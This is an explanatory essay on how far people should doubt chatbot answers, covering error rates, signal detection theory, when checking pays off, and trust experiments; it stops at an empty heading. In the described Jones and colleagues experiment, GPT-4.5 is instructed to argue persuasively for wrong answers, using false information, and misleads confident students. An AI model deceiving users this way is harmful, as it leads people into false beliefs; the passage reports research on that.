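# Calibrated scepticism toward AI outputs: whether people can learn to check consistently

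## What calibrated scepticism means and how often AI is wrong

Calibrated scepticism toward AI means doubting an answer in proportion to how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm relying on it would do if it were. Suppose a voter in Michigan's 4th congressional district asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the last day to register before the November 2026 midterm elections. In tests before the election, Claude gave deadlines for this district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the American broadcaster NPR. A voter who relied on such an answer could have missed the real deadline, and a minute on the state's election website would probably have prevented that. If the same voter had asked for yard sign ideas, scepticism would have mattered less because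 there would have been nothing to look up and little to lose.

### The terms

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on an AI's answer or adopting it. The voter who puts the chatbot's date in the calendar relies on it, even if they feel uneasy about it. Over-reliance means adopting an AI answer that is wrong, under-reliance means rejecting one that is right, and appropriate reliance means adopting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. Verification means testing an answer against something else, such as a source, a calculation or an expert. Rereading the chatbot's reply to judge how confident it sounds does not count. An AI's error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong on a given kind of question. Feedback means being told, after deciding, whether the answer was right. The voter gets feedback at the clerk's office, but a student who puts a wrong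 date in an essay may never get any.

The most troublesome confusion is between doubting more and having better discernment, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. One user rejects half at random, which on average removes 5 wrong answers and 45 right ones. Another user rejects only 10 answers, 8 of them wrong. The first user rejects five times as many answers, yet accepts more wrong ones (5 against 2) and loses far more right ones (45 against 2). The second user has better discernment, which is separate from how much a person doubts overall. Overall doubt depends on a person's threshold, meaning how convincing an answer must be before he or she accepts it. Someone who raises that threshold rejects more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Signal detection theory measures discernment and threshold separately. If people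 accept fewer wrong answers after a lesson on chatbots, they may have gained discernment or only raised their threshold, and finding out which requires measuring how many right answers they accept too.

Consistent doubt means applying the same standard to every answer of equal risk, whether or not the answer is welcome, familiar or well written. A voter who double-checks an inconveniently early deadline but accepts without checking one that leaves another week is not doubting consistently. A checking habit is a verification routine triggered by a cue in the situation, without a fresh decision each time, such as opening the official site whenever a chatbot gives a deadline.

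### Being sceptical, verifying and relying

A person can doubt an answer and still do nothing about it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbots that organisations offer to the public, therefore distinguishes scepticism from verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking, verification is checking it, and reliance is whether the response affects the person's decision.

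Each can happen without the next. A student who suspects a statistic may paste it in without verifying it because a deadline is ten minutes away. A voter may look up the registration date, find the correct one, and still go with the chatbot's date because they distrust the government website. Verification can also fail, for example if the voter lands on a page that still shows the previous election's calendar, so Blanchard and colleagues distinguish an attempted check from a successful one. The later steps can also happen without the earlier ones. People who dislike chatbots may reject an answer without checking it, and a professional fact-checker verifies even figures that look sound.

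Relying on AI output without checking it has already led to litigation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The correct information was available elsewhere on the same website.

Researchers mostly observe the last step, reliance. Nearly all of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate measure it, while only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. When reliance falls in such a study, readers tend to infer that people became more sceptical or checked more, but often the study measured neither.

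### Where the idea comes from

Researchers found the same problem decades earlier in cockpits and control rooms. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two opposite failures. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when a crew stops watching the instruments because the autopilot has always worked. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, because operators switch off an alarm that too often sounds for no reason.

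Much misuse stems from automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for information. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine fails to flag.

Disuse gets less attention but can be just as marked. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice from an AI. When the doctors were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched only about 10% of the time, and when they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer about 86% of the time. The second figure largely reflects a general reluctance to take advice rather than an ability to spot bad advice, and the doctors' accuracy rose by one percentage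 point.

*Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, argues that trust should match what a system can do, a remedy most later work adopts. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. Trust should also have good "resolution", meaning it changes when the system's capability changes, and good "specificity", meaning it attaches to a particular function or moment rather than the whole system. Someone who gives a chatbot 90% trust on everything because it is right 90% of the time overall has the right average level of trust but lacks both resolution and specificity.

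The older theory fits chatbots imperfectly. An autopilot does a few jobs, and a pilot may work with the same one for years. A chatbot answers questions about tax, poetry and chest pain in one sitting, and its maker may replace the underlying model within months, so the level of trust a user has learned from experience can soon be out of date.

### How often leading models are wrong

The most quoted figures from late 2026 are easy to misread. They come from AA-Omniscience, a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis from 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is only 4% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, whereas in September Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. It would be natural to conclude that GPT-6 Astra gets 51% of its answers wrong.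 That is not what the number means. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, gives the formula:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model guessed wrongly when it should have abstained, so "guessing rate" would be a better name.

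A model can have a low guessing rate and still answer few questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers must be wrong, and on the remaining 9% it gave a partial answer or none. Its guessing rate, the share of questions it failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, is then 12 out of 21, or about 57%. A hypothetical model that answers 30 questions in 100 correctly, gets 3 wrong and declines the other 67 has a guessing rate of 3 out of 70, or about 4%. The gap is much smaller if we count only the questions each model answered either rightly or wrongly. The hypothetical model is wrong on about 9% of those and Claude on about 13%, and Claude is useful far more often. In the real table, LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current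 standards, has the third-lowest guessing rate, at 8%. A low rate is a sign that a model often declines questions it cannot answer correctly, which is worth something to a user who cannot check.

Models have improved quickly on both counts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, when the test came out, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis recorded a guessing rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. The questions have meanwhile become harder, because the firm removed those that models had largely mastered. They also test what a model has stored, whereas many chatbots can search the web. For both reasons, even the 12% is a poor guide to everyday use.

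A current error rate for ordinary questions is hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement, lists 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", but the accompanying text suggests that this test measures the model's false claims about its own capabilities. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the figure changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day, and quotes two Stanford researchers who complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the number of test items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document for the same model, tests factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged for errors. OpenAI warns that error rates on such a selection should be much higher than in normal use, but the test is still useful for comparing models, and Astra made substantially fewer factual errors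 than its predecessor.

The test that comes closest to measuring errors in ordinary use is a year old. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 thousands of prompts it had designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model with web access graded the responses. According to Aigazine, 0.8% of the claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of the responses contained at least one major error. The second figure is higher because a response makes many claims. If seven independent claims each have a 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 5.5%. A user who copies out a whole answer is therefore more likely to pick up an error than one who takes a single fact from it.

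A second estimate comes from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The AI company Oumi ran questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers, through Google Search. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that about 91% of the overviews contained the correct answer. According to The Decoder, an earlier round in October 2025 found 85%. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. The second objection is fair, and probably means that the 9% error rate overstates how often the overviews are wrong in everyday use. On the first, Webb notes that Gemini models' scores on a corrected version of the set are within about 3% of their scores on the original.

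Oumi also found that only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. Another 52% gave the right answer but included at least one claim that the cited text did not support. The exact split deserves some caution because Oumi sells tools for detecting unsupported claims, and AI judges did most of the grading, with people checking a small sample. Still, a user who checks the cited source will often fail to find what the overview attributed to it, even when the answer is right.

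A reasonable guess is that, at the end of 2026, the best chatbots get a few in every hundred everyday factual questions wrong. This estimate is rough, and it would be badly off for many kinds of question.

### Why no single level of trust fits

The voting study behind the Michigan example, which the consultancy Dewey Square Group carried out for a nonprofit, covered seven chatbots and AI search tools. In data from October 2026, it found that 13.9% of answers about the logistics of voting were outdated or inaccurate. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Claude did worst in this study although a Claude model leads the table on AA-Omniscience, but the two tests may not have used the same version. Chatbots appear to do even worse on financial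 questions. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that major models failed to answer correctly in 57% of cases.

These models belong to the same generation as those that solve research mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert questions. How hard a task is for a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Anyone with the right web page open can find a registration deadline, but deadlines vary by place and change between elections, and old versions stay online. A user who judged AI by its mathematics would trust it too much on deadlines, and a user who had been given a wrong deadline might ignore it on mathematics.

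An AI's accuracy also depends on its supporting tools. Forlini reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, Astra scored 99.9% with a powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set. Users rarely know which set they are getting.

The harm caused by mistakes can vary even when the error rate stays the same. In the voting study, 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. These were fewer than half of the answers that were wrong or outdated. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation. One of them trusted ChatGPT completely where an error would be harmless, but "if it has to be correct, then it's more like 70-80%". Higher stakes don't make an answer less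 likely to be right, but they should raise the confidence people require before relying on it. The instinct to be more careful when more depends on the answer is therefore sound, and these respondents are practising calibrated scepticism if they described themselves accurately.

Knowing the kind of question matters because the answer itself gives few signs of whether it is right. A language model produces likely continuations of text, and the same process generates its true and false sentences, so a wrong date looks just like a right one. Blanchard and colleagues write that correct and hallucinated responses can share "fluency, confidence, and rhetorical coherence". In human writing, polish is at least some evidence of care or knowledge, and readers who have learned to rely on it do the same with chatbots. Ryser and colleagues review earlier experiments which found that people trust well-structured,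 fluent output more whether or not it is true, and trust answers with references even when the references are invented.

That leaves two possible triggers for doubt. One is something in the response itself, such as a contradiction or a clash with what the reader already knows. This trigger fails on subjects people know little about, which is where they most need help. The other is knowing that a type of content, such as deadlines or citations, is often wrong or matters a lot. The second looks far more promising for the Michigan voter, who cannot see that the date is wrong but could know that such dates often are. It is less clear whether people scrutinise answers more in such categories, and Blanchard and colleagues found no study that had varied the category to test this.

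## The theory of when to check an answer

The Michigan voter who knows that chatbots often get deadlines wrong still has to decide whether this date looks sound enough to accept and, if it doesn't, whether it is worth looking up. Signal detection theory describes how people sort answers by how convincing they look. Comparing the time and effort of a check with its benefits then shows when it is worth making.

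### Discernment and threshold

Engineers developed signal detection theory for radar operators, who had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who look for faults in an AI's output. Suppose a reader finds each answer more or less convincing. Right answers are more convincing on average, but some wrong answers look excellent and some right ones look odd. The reader accepts every answer that is convincing enough to pass his or her threshold and rejects the rest.

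Two rates describe the outcome. The hit rate is the share of right answers that the reader accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that he or she accepts. (Some researchers call it a hit when a person catches an error, which gives the same result for discernment.) The usual measure of discernment is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means right and wrong answers look equally convincing to this person. A d′ of 1 means the average right answer looks one standard deviation more convincing than the average wrong one. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the threshold as minus half the sum of the same two z values, which is negative for a lenient reader and positive for a strict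 one.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a user accepts 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The user's d′, a measure of how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, is 1.28 − 0.52, or about 0.76. Shown one right and one wrong answer side by side, this user would find the right one more convincing about 70% of the time. If a warning about AI mistakes made the user stricter but no better at telling the answers apart, the two acceptance rates might fall to 75% and 47%, leaving d′ about the same. If a lesson instead taught the user to spot errors, the rates might become 90% and 40%, and d′ would rise to about 1.53.

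| | Right answers accepted (of 950) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 855 | 35 | 0.76 |
| After the warning | about 713 | about 23 | 0.76 |
| After the lesson | 855 | 20 | 1.53 |

The warning keeps people from accepting about 12 errors, but it also leads them to discard about 142 right answers. The lesson keeps them from accepting 15 errors without leading them to discard any additional right answers. An experiment that counted only accepted errors would make the warning look almost as good as the lesson. Real interventions can have the same flaw as the warning. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found that the interventions it tested tended to reduce useful reliance along with over-reliance.

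### Where the threshold should be

Users sometimes need a stricter threshold. The warning in the example does more good than harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than about twelve times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is plausible for a drug dose but not for a film recommendation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, therefore treats over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict.

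The best threshold also depends on how common errors are. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a threshold midway between the two groups is best only if accepting a wrong answer is 19 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If the error rate falls to 1%, accepting a wrong answer has to be 99 times as harmful for that threshold to remain best. A user should therefore become more lenient as an AI improves, unless accepting a wrong answer also becomes more harmful.

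If both mistakes do equal harm, doubting a good AI easily backfires. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, analyse yes-or-no decisions, in which anyone who overrides a right recommendation ends up with the wrong answer. They show that a person will always be less accurate than the AI alone if the share of recommendations he or she follows is below

2 × AI accuracy − 100%

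For an AI that is 95% accurate, the limit is 90%, because someone who overrides 110 of 1,000 recommendations can correct at most the 50 wrong ones, so at least 60 of the overrides are mistakes. In all three rows of the table, the user accepts fewer than 900 answers, so on yes-or-no questions they would have done better to accept everything, even after the lesson. Chatbot users are usually in a better position, because they can look up an answer they distrust instead of assuming the opposite.

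In experiments, many people are too strict about switching to an AI's answer once they have formed their own view. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.43 and a strict threshold. The same calculation gives a d′ slightly below zero for the dermatologists Küper and colleagues tested, because they switched slightly more often when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

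The remedy differs from task to task. When people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, about chance. Following the AI more often would have helped them a great deal. When the task was to judge whether book reviews were positive or negative, people and AI were about equally accurate and people's threshold for following the AI was already close to neutral, so only better discernment could have made much difference.

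### Measuring which weakness costs more

A person can lose out by following an AI too often, too rarely, or on the wrong occasions. Most experiments cannot separate these losses, because they count every accepted wrong answer as over-reliance, even when accepting it was the best choice at the time. Someone who accepts an answer that has a 95% chance of being right has decided sensibly, even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

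*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares each participant with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI instead of their own first answer. The right level of reliance is the level the ideal decision-maker would show.

Suppose a participant would score 80 points by always following the AI and fewer by never following it. An ideal decision-maker, who picks the answer more likely to be right on each question, would score 90, but the participant scores 82. To explain the 8-point gap, Guo and colleagues calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the participant did but could still choose when. If that score is 89, the participant lost 1 point by following the AI too often or too rarely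 (the reliance loss) and 7 points by choosing the wrong occasions to follow it (the discrimination loss). Guo and colleagues then divide both losses by 10, the most that combining the participant's judgement with the AI's could add to the score of 80, which gives 10% and 70%. Because most of the loss comes from choosing the wrong occasions, this participant has little to gain from a general instruction to trust the AI less.

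Guo and colleagues found much the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations led people to over-rely on it. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

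The ideal score is somewhat too high, which inflates the discrimination loss, because it treats the outcomes in the data as the true odds, which no participant could have known. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate, though. In the hotel review task, which they also reanalysed, people who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of the words that influenced its verdict. Knowing how often the AI was right apparently helped people choose when to follow it.

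### When a check is worth its cost

Up to this point the user has judged answers only by how they look. A check brings in outside evidence, but it takes time or money. It is worth making when

p × s × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, s the chance that the check catches the error if there is one, L the loss from relying on a wrong answer, and c the cost of the check.

In the voting study, 5.9% of answers contained an error that could mislead a voter. Suppose the Michigan voter would give up three hours to avoid missing the election, and checking the official website would catch a wrong date nine times in ten. Checking is then worth 0.059 × 0.9 × 180 minutes, or nearly ten minutes, and takes about one minute.

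Suppose an analyst wants to put a chatbot's figure in an internal memo. A mistake would take three hours to fix, and a check takes four minutes and catches 80% of errors. If 5% of such figures are wrong, the check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 180 = 7.2 minutes on average, so it is worth making. If a better model reduces the error rate to 1%, the same check saves only 1.4 minutes, which is less than the time it takes. At that error rate, the check would be worth making only if a mistake took more than 500 minutes (over eight hours) to fix. Someone who checks less after a model improves is therefore not necessarily complacent.

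In the rule, p is the chance that a particular answer is wrong, so discernment helps the user decide what to check. In the first row of the table, the user finds 110 answers unconvincing, and 15 of them, or about 14%, are wrong. Of the 890 convincing answers, about 4% are wrong. If a check is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 10%, the user should check only the unconvincing answers. If checking is easier, or an error would cause a greater loss, it may be worth checking them all.

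The rule leaves out the loss when a check leads someone to reject a right answer, as can happen when an outdated web page contradicts a correct date. If this happens often, the expected loss from it has to be added to c.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people respond to the effort and benefits of checking in roughly this way. In five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the AI's proposed route on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so these participants could quickly check the suggestion by tracing the route by eye.

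On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes, where checking without it was laborious, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy, so participants were not simply rejecting more suggestions, whether right or wrong. When the AI's route appeared as written directions ("left, up, right"), which are much harder to follow, people over-relied about as much as with no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw this version.

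Another of the studies varied the benefit by paying participants a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved, and over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus. In the last study, participants gave up more pay for the highlighted route when the maze was harder, and they gave up more for it than for written directions.

The results support the parts of the rule about the effort of checking and the loss from error. They show that people adjust their checking in the right direction, but not that they check the right amount. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy at 80%, so they did not test whether people check less when errors become rarer. Participants had also practised with the AI and learned at once whether each answer was right, which gave them a fair idea of how often it failed. Finally, they could see the flaw in a wrong route through a maze, whereas someone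 given a wrong registration deadline has to look outside the chatbot to find the error.

### Why a check should be independent

People can easily overestimate s, the chance that a check catches an error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a check flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Then 20 wrong answers and 855 right ones pass. An answer that passes has a 20 in 875 chance of being wrong, or about 2.3%, down from 10% before the check. If the check catches only 30% of errors, 70 wrong answers pass along with the 855 right ones, and the chance falls only to about 7.6%, so the user learns very little from checking.

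Asking the same model again is likely to be a weak check of this kind, though the 30% is only an illustration. A model that has picked up last year's deadline will probably give it again. A check is less useful if it tends to fail on the same answers as the AI, and a second check adds less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. When an answer with a 10% chance of error passes two checks that each catch 80% of errors, and miss different ones at random, that chance falls to about 0.5%. If the second check always gives the same result as the first, the chance stays at 2.3%, where it was after one check.

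A model from a different company may have the same weakness, so agreement between several chatbots is weaker evidence than it looks. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports over a million trials with six models from four families. The models reliably detected fabricated statistics when examining them in isolation, but treated them as valid when combining several sources. Even when a model's reasoning noted the fabrication, its answer endorsed the source. Someone using AI to check an answer would probably do better to ask about one claim at a time than to request an overall summary.

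Independence also matters when people do the checking. Berger and colleagues compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with one in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. They calculated the results for separate judgements from decisions that people had made without AI. Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

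Those gains came from cases in which the AI was right. In those cases, the tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time, whereas people who received its advice directly switched to it only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, however, the tie-breakers still sided with it 53% of the time. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people as well, so keeping two judgements apart does not guarantee that their errors are independent. For a voter registration deadline, the state's election office is a better check than a second opinion because it has the date on record.

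### Learning the error rate from experience

To apply the rule, a user also needs to know p, and personal experience gives a poor estimate of it when errors are rare. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that n answers in a row are all right is 0.99ⁿ, so a user has to check 299 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At an error rate of 5%, 59 are enough. If the checks catch only 80% of errors, the number for a 1% error rate rises to 373.

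A run of right answers is weak evidence that an AI is reliable. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time gives twenty right answers in a row about 82% of the time, and one that is wrong 5% of the time does so about 36% of the time. The analyst with the memo should check figures only from the less accurate AI, but can learn little from twenty right answers about which one is in use.

In practice the problem is worse, because a user would have to count separately for each kind of question and start again with each new model. Users won't check 299 registration deadlines. When they don't check an answer, they can also mistake an error for a success. Ordinary users therefore depend on experts who test AI systems on thousands of questions. Users also find it hard to stay attentive when errors are rare, so they may miss the few that occur.

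### Whether people are vigilant by nature

People had to decide whom to believe long before there were computers, and some researchers think evolution has equipped them to do it. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed by others. They compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but also watch where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. On this view, vigilance is compatible with all but blind trust, and even makes trust possible.

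Vigilance can focus on the source or on the content. A good source has the right information (competence) and intends to share it (benevolence). Both can vary with the topic and the situation. For example, a dealer may know a lot about Japanese prints but be less reliable when selling one. Vigilance towards content means judging whether the message is believable, for example by whether it fits with what the listener already knows. Sperber and colleagues accept that matching trust precisely to topic and circumstance takes mental effort, so people often fall back on a general impression of the speaker.

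One objection is that people believe what they hear by default and doubt it only afterwards. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read invented facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. As predicted, participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to spend effort on these statements, because nothing of interest to them followed from them. When other researchers used statements whose falsity mattered, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically. This fits the checking rule, since people who have nothing to lose from an error have little reason to look for one.

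*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews a wider body of evidence and argues that people's vigilance works well, contrary to a long tradition that portrays them as gullible. People compare messages with their background beliefs and adjust their trust to the source's competence and benevolence. *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (Mercier, 2021) adds that these mechanisms lead people to reject messages that clash with their prior beliefs. This protects them against many falsehoods, but it can also make them reject a correct answer that surprises them.

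In *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), the philosopher Kourken Michaelian argues that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest, rather than because listeners are vigilant. He draws on research showing that people are generally bad at detecting lies. Sperber replies in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that this honesty is itself largely an effect of vigilance, since speakers who expect listeners to catch them out have a reason to tell the truth.

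Neither side gives much reason to expect that natural vigilance will be enough for chatbots. On Michaelian's view, people have always depended more on honest speakers than on their own ability to spot falsehoods. Sperber and Mercier think people do have a real ability, but that it developed for dealing with other people. Sperber and colleagues regard deception as the main danger in human communication, and think other people make honest mistakes no more often than we do. When a chatbot gives a wrong deadline, there is usually no motive behind the mistake, so looking for one won't expose the error.

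Past accuracy is a better cue, and even three-year-olds consider it when choosing whom to believe. It works well with a friend who makes frequent mistakes that are soon discovered. But someone using a chatbot that is wrong once in a hundred answers may see only correct answers for months and then get the wrong date for an important deadline.

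## Experiments on whether people notice that an AI is unreliable

Someone whose chatbot is wrong once in a hundred answers is unlikely to learn this from experience. In 2026, three research teams published experiments in which unreliability was much easier to notice, because the AI assistants were wrong on half of the questions or on nearly all of them. People still adjusted surprisingly little. In the experiments that directly compared participants who learned from outside the conversation which answers had been wrong with participants who didn't, a bad record made a difference only for those who did.

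### Four wrong answers in a row

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave 123 students 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. The questions were hard enough that students got only about half of them right, as they would have by guessing.

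After answering all 30 questions and rating their confidence, each student discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. GPT-4.5 had instructions to argue for one of the two answers as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Their own instructions had warned them that the AI might be wrong.

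The fifth question was one the student had felt very unsure about, and the assistant always argued against the student's first answer. The assistant was right on this question about half the time in all three groups, so a difference between the groups would reflect its record on the first four questions. Students adopted its answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had never been right. Jones and colleagues estimate that students this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance.

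In a second experiment, 128 students did the same without learning the correct answers, and the assistant's record made no difference. A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time the last question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often students who talked to the assistant adopted its last answer.

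| | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students without feedback seem to have treated the assistant that had never been right the same as the one that had always been right. In the last row, the assistant that had never been right persuaded more people, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

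Feedback clearly helped students who had a bad assistant, but it made students with a good one easier to mislead. Among those who had seen the good assistant proved right on all four earlier questions, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of when it disagreed, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. Their trust was understandable, since on two of those four questions the assistant had been right when they were confidently wrong.

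Feedback taught the students how far to trust this assistant (a change in threshold, in signal detection theory), but they got no better at judging its individual answers. In the first experiment, they adopted the assistant's last answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong. That corresponds to a d′ of about −0.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from no discernment.

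Discernment came instead from what people already knew. Across all four experiments, people who were only 50% confident beforehand gave in to right and wrong arguments about equally often. Among those who were 90% confident, Jones and colleagues estimate that 77% of the people who were wrong let the assistant correct them, while 60% of the people who were right let it mislead them. That is modest discernment (a d′ of about 0.5), and people seldom ask a chatbot about things they are 90% sure of.

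### Why a wrong answer teaches so little

Feedback mattered so much because of how the experiment was designed. Each student had been confidently right about two of the first four questions and confidently wrong about the other two. An assistant that was always right agreed with the student's two correct answers and disagreed with the two wrong ones, while an assistant that was always wrong did the reverse. Either way, the assistant agreed twice and disagreed twice, so a student who wasn't told the correct answers could tell which kind it was only from the quality of its arguments.

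Students did respond to the quality of the arguments. In the third experiment, when students who received no feedback disagreed with the assistant on one of the first four questions, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet the students who had resisted wrong arguments were no more suspicious of the assistant on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. This is reasonable for someone who can't look up the answer, because either side in a disagreement may be wrong.

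Some students noticed problems with the assistant but followed it anyway. In the first experiment, students' trust in the assistant that had never been right fell much further than their reliance on it. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but most still adopted its last answer. In the second experiment, students correctly estimated that the always-right assistant had made fewer errors than the other two.

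Jones and colleagues found that trust in the assistant was high from the first conversation and fell when people saw evidence of errors. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and to trust the assistant more as it proved itself. Missing feedback is a bigger problem when users start out trusting, because those who never hear about errors have no reason to become less trusting.

Outside the laboratory, feedback is usually much worse than it was in these experiments. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting mistakes. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A job application can be rejected for many reasons besides the cover letter a chatbot wrote, and some historical questions never get a definite answer.

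The experiment was harder than ordinary life in one respect, however, because Jones and colleagues selected questions that people often get wrong. Students were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. People's firm beliefs about their own street, job or family are presumably right far more often. When a chatbot contradicts one of those beliefs, the user has much better evidence that the chatbot is wrong, and could learn something about its reliability without outside feedback.

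### Bare hints and human advisers

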